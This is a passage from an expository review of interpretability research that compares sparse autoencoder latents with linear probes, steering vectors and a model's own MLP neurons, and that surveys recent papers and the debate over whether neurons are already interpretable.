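Interpretability scores were 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one, where guessing would give 0.5. These scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is fully trained. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7. That is still surprisingly many for random readout directions, and a good reason to report such baselines alongside any new SAE.

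### Latents as classifiers

If latents correspond to concepts, they should make good classifiers, especially when labelled examples are scarce, because choosing a few latents should take less data than fitting a direction with thousands of coordinates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they picked the latents of a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a linear classifier to those. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe).

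One study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifiers to a researcher's existing methods would improve results. For each task, it selected the method that did best on validation data and measured that method's performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered average test performance. They brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes, and they did no better than logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong.

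Classifiers built from latents often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After translation into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase. Feature absorption, the subject of *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), can cause similar gaps within one language.

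An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of this kind of advantage to a weak baseline. When both methods read only the last token of a text, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. The share rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE classifiers used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text while the baselines still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7 percent once the baselines could also use all the tokens. In a comparison of eight SAE designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer designs did not perform significantly better.

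Researchers at Google DeepMind had developed the gated and JumpReLU designs. In a March 2025 update cited by Korznikov and colleagues, the lab's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in text and for steering Gemma 2 models to write about them. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, which should have given SAEs an advantage. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples written with a language model's help. To score steering, another model rated how well each response included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one very low rating lowers it sharply.

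| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best fits the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
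| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The linear probe is among the best detectors and the worst steering methods. We would expect this, because a probe learns a readout direction, which differs from a feature direction. The difference between class averages, which estimates a feature direction, steers more than twice as well as the probe.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection of concepts comes from bad descriptions of their latents. Using labelled examples instead of descriptions to choose the latent raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still barely better than counting words. It didn't improve steering, so the latent that best detects a concept is evidently often not the one that best produces it.

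In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply from May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen found better latents by matching those of Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches after filtering out rare tags and latents with little effect on the output. With these latents and tags, steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* on several forums. Prompting still scored higher than steering. It had also improved, possibly because the tags are simpler than the automatic descriptions.

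The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen tested SAEs only on concepts with a well-matched latent, while they took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, where LoRA had to learn whatever concepts it was given. Selection also seems to matter in their own controls. With the old descriptions, randomly chosen latents scored about as badly as in *AxBench*, but the selected latents steered better. So SAEs contain some latents that steer well, but not necessarily one for a particular concept.

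### Changing one latent

Steering with an SAE usually means clamping, in which the researcher fixes one latent's coefficient at a chosen value α. To avoid damaging the rest of the activation, the usual method adds the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ back afterwards. Since the decoder only adds up its terms, everything except the clamped latent cancels:

h_new = h + (α − zᵢ)aᵢ

The intervention therefore tests one direction and the value of one coefficient. If it works, it confirms nothing about the other latents, and the SAE's reconstruction error stays in the model and still affects the output.

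Setting α far above its normal range shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but the model may never use the direction that way. Jørgensen and Hansen, who tried values from 100 to 575, describe steering as "controlled damage". Ablation, which sets α to zero, is a better test of normal use because it removes only what the latent contributed to that text. But if two latents have nearly the same direction and effect, removing one may change little even though the model relies on what they share.

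Feature circuits extend these tests from single latents to a whole computation. A circuit is a graph whose nodes are latents from several layers and whose edges measure how much changing one latent affects a later latent or the output. This approach has produced some of the best practical results for SAEs. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Marks and co-workers used feature circuits in 2024 to find and remove bias in a classifier. In other studies from that year, when labelled data was scarce, ablating latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), and SAEs identified misaligned features in a model of human preferences.

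Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each of these studies examines one example in detail, with baselines of varying quality. They also cite failures in which fixing the values of related latents was less effective than the baselines at making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge, and latents in GPT-2 were worse than the model's own neurons at separating different facts about places.

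Reconstruction error also affects circuits built from SAE latents. If the researcher keeps the error terms, part of the computation bypasses the latents in the graph. Without them, the researcher is studying a model with a higher loss, which can rise further with each layer that has an SAE.

### Looking for something unknown

The classification and steering tests start from a concept that someone has already named and can illustrate with examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this suits supervised methods, which require a known concept. An SAE can produce candidate concepts before anyone knows what to look for.

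Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two datasets by examining latents. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models put the share of mislabelled sentences at 25 percent. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a latent that distinguished the two responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about AI writing.

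In both cases, the researchers later reached the same conclusion with logistic regression, and they treat this as evidence against SAEs. But they ran those checks after they had learned from the latents what to look for, so they might not have found the problems as easily without an SAE. The grammar latent also classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than logistic regression did. Still, two anecdotes are weak evidence that SAEs have a general advantage. A fair test would give the same dataset to researchers with and without SAEs and count the real problems each group finds.

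Another use does not require any latent to have a meaning. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use SAEs to detect inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Their energy score for an activation is

|h − ĥ|²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where s is the median squared error on training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent i is active. The score is high if the SAE reconstructs the activation badly or needs rare latents to do it. One unit of a latent that is active on 1 percent of examples adds about 4.6, while one that is active on half of them adds nothing.

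In a small transformer trained on children's stories without spelling mistakes, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30 percent more latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5 percent of the words lowered accuracy on exam questions from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, and the number of active latents again rose with the number of typos. A score based on this count also helped to choose training data. Fine-tuning the small model on high-scoring samples gave a final loss more than 3 percent lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring tenth. Because the method counts latents without interpreting them, it matters less that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. Other methods detect unusual inputs without an SAE, for example by measuring how far an activation lies from typical ones, and latent counting should be compared against them.

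### Bad training or a wrong picture?

Most of these results are evidence against SAEs rather than against linear features. The methods that beat SAEs at steering include ReFT-r1 and the difference between class averages, both of which add a single vector to the activation. In classification, the strongest commonly used alternative is a linear probe. If concepts had no linear directions, these methods would have done badly too.

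If features are linearly accessible, probes should be hard to beat. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and a probe with enough examples can find the right direction without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. The failure of SAE classifiers to beat probes is therefore weaker evidence against the features than the results on artificial data, where the true features were known and most SAE designs missed them.

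Bushnaq raises a different objection that would apply even to a perfectly trained dictionary. A model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is then a direction in this space, a particular mixture of attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. All 1,050 features are one-dimensional, and an inner product can read each of them approximately.

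The animal terms alone add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute terms, so the sum of all 1,050 features is twice the activation. Linear representation therefore fails for the full set, even though every feature the model uses is linearly accessible.

If the dictionary contained only the 1,000 animal directions, a circuit that uses size would have a thousand small connections, and with only the 50 attribute directions, a circuit about elephants would have fifty connections. A researcher could include all 1,050 directions and halve every coefficient to keep the sum correct, but every circuit would then look messy because about half of its input would seem to come from the wrong kind of feature.

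One reply in the discussion is that the attributes are the real features, since this model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq accepts the premise but answers that some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and a graph made only of attributes would not show those circuits. The disagreement is partly about whether features are the parts that make up an activation or the quantities that circuits read from it. These are the same in an ordinary sparse dictionary but differ in Bushnaq's example.

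The example is hypothetical, and Bushnaq only guesses that such cases are common in language models. If they are, a better sparsity penalty or a larger dictionary would not solve the problem. Bushnaq suggests starting from the computation instead, by splitting the model's weights into simple circuits and taking as features the directions that those circuits read from and write to.

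## Could the model's own neurons serve instead of a learned dictionary?

A single MLP neuron is the simplest circuit that reads from and writes to the residual stream. Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows programme argued that neurons are much easier to understand than this suggests, but others soon disputed their claim.

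### A dictionary that comes with the model

A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. This vector is the neuron's column in the down projection, the matrix that converts an MLP's neuron values back into d numbers. If zₙ is the activation of neuron n at some token and wₙ is its output vector, the stream after layer L is

h = embedding + attention outputs + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

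where the sum covers every neuron in the first L layers, and some models also add constant biases. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons and a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Its 442,368 output vectors therefore form an overcomplete set with 108 vectors per dimension.

No one has to learn this dictionary or search for the code, because the model computes every coefficient itself. The sum also has no reconstruction error. But the code isn't necessarily sparse, and the neurons don't account for the embedding or for what attention copies from other positions.

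Most current models use gated neurons. Each takes two inner products with the residual stream, a gate reading g and an "up" reading u, and its activation is SiLU(g) times u. With g = 2 and u = −3, the activation is 1.76 × (−3), or about −5.3, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. Researchers therefore describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A gated neuron has two readout directions and one feature direction, and these can differ. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared these directions in 12 models. They found that neurons that add roughly the same direction they detect dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards neurons that reduce it.

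The *Neuron Persona Library* tested each neuron's output vector in Qwen3-8B by adding it alone to the residual stream, in both directions, and asking the model "Who are you?" In about 4 percent of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The added vectors were 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical activation, probably far more than one neuron normally contributes, so the replies are weak evidence of what the neurons ordinarily do.

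### Superposition in the stream and across neurons

Suppose three neurons write to a two-dimensional stream, with the Mercedes-Benz directions as their output vectors, and each neuron detects exactly one property. The stream is in superposition because it holds three features in two dimensions. Every code of the form (2 + t, 1 + t, t) produces h = (3/2, √3/2), so h alone doesn't determine which code occurred, but recording the neurons directly shows that it was (2, 1, 0).

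Superposition across neurons is the claim that an MLP represents more features than it has neurons, so that features correspond to combinations of neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on neuron activations to undo this superposition. SAEs trained on the residual stream, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, address a different kind, superposition in the residual stream.

Evidence that neurons have single meanings is evidence only against superposition across neurons. It would make superposition in the residual stream almost certain, because if even a tenth of Qwen3-8B's neurons wrote distinct features, the stream would hold more than ten features per dimension. These features would still interfere with each other in later layers, which read the stream through inner products and don't receive the earlier neurons' activations separately.

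### Were the early vision models misread?

The case for superposition across neurons began with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Its best-known polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, researchers including Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that Cammarata calls an informal working hypothesis, argues that both examples were errors.

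The journalist 高允毅 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, recounts Cammarata's new interpretations of the neurons. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, so pointed fox faces and flames also activate it, while round shapes make its activation negative. The "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and their signal later divides between separate car and dog circuits. The original interpretation required some later neuron to recover the car signal from the combination, and Cammarata says that none does.

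He attributes the mistake partly to the tools. Researchers used to synthesise the image that most activated a neuron, and because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, the synthetic images were full of whiskers and fur. The new method keeps the activations of synthetic images close to those of real photographs and also examines what most suppresses a neuron.

Cammarata also blamed the architecture for neurons being hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After he added improvements in network design that came after InceptionV1, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that all were broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car rather than to a mixture of unrelated things.

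高允毅 also describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten were interpretable but broader, and one replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that a network with too few neurons will always pack unrelated features together. But the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed features together only when the features were rare, and dropped the less important ones when features were common. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the test is weak evidence about language models, where a feature may be active on one token in a million.

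*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, another early image network, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components did. An outdated architecture might be the cause here too, although Cammarata maintains that even the original InceptionV1 was not tangled.

For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its job step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later also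 "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Recursive generalization makes the count even more subjective. "Iy" and "do it yourself" share a history but no obvious property, and someone monitoring the model would still need to know which of them had activated the neuron. An investigator who tries hard enough can find something in common between almost any two inputs, so a description is more convincing if it predicts new cases.

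### Comparing neurons with SAE latents

Neurons got a poor reputation partly because earlier circuit studies compared SAE latents with the coordinates of an MLP's output, after the down projection. The comparison was unsuitable because those coordinate axes are arbitrary, unlike those of the neuron activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neuron activations instead in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

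Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". They scored each neuron at each token position by the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the difference between the verbs' scores. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores and set the rest to their average values. A circuit is faithful if it preserves the preference for the right verb, and complete if ablating it removes that preference.

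With a standard way of computing gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. With corrections like those of the R-lens, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAEs. Another task required the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing them changed the answer.

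These are fair comparisons on simple behaviours. But setting the other neurons to their average activations preserves everything the test sentences have in common, including that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons account for the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and most of the model's computation on the sentence happens outside the circuit.

### How many neurons matter at each token?

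*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) tested neurons on ordinary text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in this model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

The rough rule used earlier is that a tenfold cut in training compute raises loss by 12 percent, so this is equivalent to training with a little over half the compute. The SAE for GPT-4 replaced activations at only one layer, and the effect was equivalent to training with a tenth of the compute. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the neurons clearly do well.

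The 92.2 percent figure, however, omits the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons when that expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

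inneratom-ai applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by factors from 1.4 to 20. In the largest Gemma 3 model, it comes to about 4,600 neurons in each of 62 layers, whereas SAEs typically use between 32 and a few hundred latents. SAEs usually do more damage to the loss, so part of this difference comes from the stricter limit. Even so, a list of 4,600 active neurons per layer is not something a person can read.

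Goodfire's use of a mixture-of-experts model also matters. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in such models are much less polysemantic than those in dense models. One reason may be that the router sends each expert only certain kinds of token. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. Much of the neurons' apparent clarity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar in his audits, but inneratom-ai has not finished a labelling study of his 90 percent claim.

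### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues also counted the distinct roles each neuron plays. For a neuron's important activations, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more causal effect than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They included random directions as baselines, which were necessary because clustering can find a few groups in almost any data. If a random mixture of neurons had as few modes as a real neuron, a low count would not show that neurons are natural units.

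They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A model can still use such a neuron if other active neurons indicate which meaning applies, but then the meaning depends on a combination of neurons, as it would under superposition. The two views are therefore the same for neurons with several unrelated modes, and differ mainly over how common such neurons are.

AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in words. To test whether the descriptions were predictive, another model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was 95 percent accurate at telling such passages from random text, but most of the passages it flags could still be wrong if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the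 100 where the neuron fires strongly, along with about 5,000 others, so only about 2 percent of the flagged passages would be correct.

The other two tests are harder to pass. When Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description, they undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture more than a vague topic, at least for strong activations. Weak activations are less predictable, and Tigges and colleagues find that they influence the model less.

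The choice of text may affect all these measurements. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable for predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. A neuron with one mode on ordinary text might have others on such inputs, which would particularly interest a safety researcher.

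### What a neuron writes

Most studies label a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at its output instead. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B activates for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

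A neuron always adds the same vector, changing only its size and sign, so it can have many triggers but a consistent effect. Shone and Dunlap read these output vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. The true figure could be higher, since the J-lens can identify only concepts that have a token. The result also leaves some ambiguity about inputs, because knowing that a neuron added "John" doesn't tell us whether the model is dealing with passwords or the Bible.

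They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that one dictionary of output vectors can serve most layers, though probably not all. If the directions' meanings had changed completely from layer to layer, each layer would need its own dictionary.

In the companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for practical tasks using their descriptions, top-activating passages and J-lens readings. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. SAE latents also tend to do worse than trained classifiers, and they require training a dictionary first.

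### From single neurons to behaviour

A model may have readable neurons and still do most things with combinations of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact seems to be spread over several readable paths. That is less troubling than a fact hidden among unrelated neurons, but removing the fact still requires finding most of the paths.

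*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found a similar pattern for concepts when it learned sparse combinations of neurons. Related features, such as the days of the week, share a core set of neurons, and each also has a few exclusive ones. Someone could therefore label every neuron for "Tuesday" correctly without noticing that they form a group.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata himself considers the importance of combinations an open question. It also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings. Neel Nanda said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture.

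Hilton's figure is not a measurement, but the objection behind it is reasonable. Researchers have used neurons to explain how models handle verb agreement and answer two-step geography questions, but not how a model plans a long task or decides to deceive someone. Labelling hundreds of thousands of active neurons would not by itself explain such behaviour. SAE circuits have not explained it either, so the objection doesn't favour learned dictionaries over neurons.

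### What would be left for learned dictionaries?

If most neurons in dense models have one meaning, on unusual text as well as ordinary text, then SAEs trained on neuron values lose their original purpose. They would replace readable units with approximations and add reconstruction error. Transcoders, which replace a layer's neurons with a larger set of units, would be hard to justify for the same reason. 高允毅 reports that SAE features in InceptionV1 responded several times more broadly than the neurons they were supposed to separate.

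Even if neurons are readable, dictionaries would still be useful if thousands of neurons matter in each layer. A latent could then summarise the group of neurons that together represent "Tuesday". Researchers could judge how faithfully the latent represents its group by comparing it with the neurons' recorded activations, whereas they can't compare a latent with features that nobody can observe directly.

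If many neurons turn out to have several unrelated modes, or if their descriptions fail outside ordinary text, the original argument for learned dictionaries still holds. Neurons could also prove interpretable in mixture-of-experts models but not in dense ones, and researchers would then need learned features only for the dense models.

The case for SAEs on the residual stream depends less on this dispute. Such an SAE describes the whole activation at once, including information that attention has moved from other positions. A researcher using neurons as the dictionary has to trace that information back through the attention heads to the neurons that wrote it.
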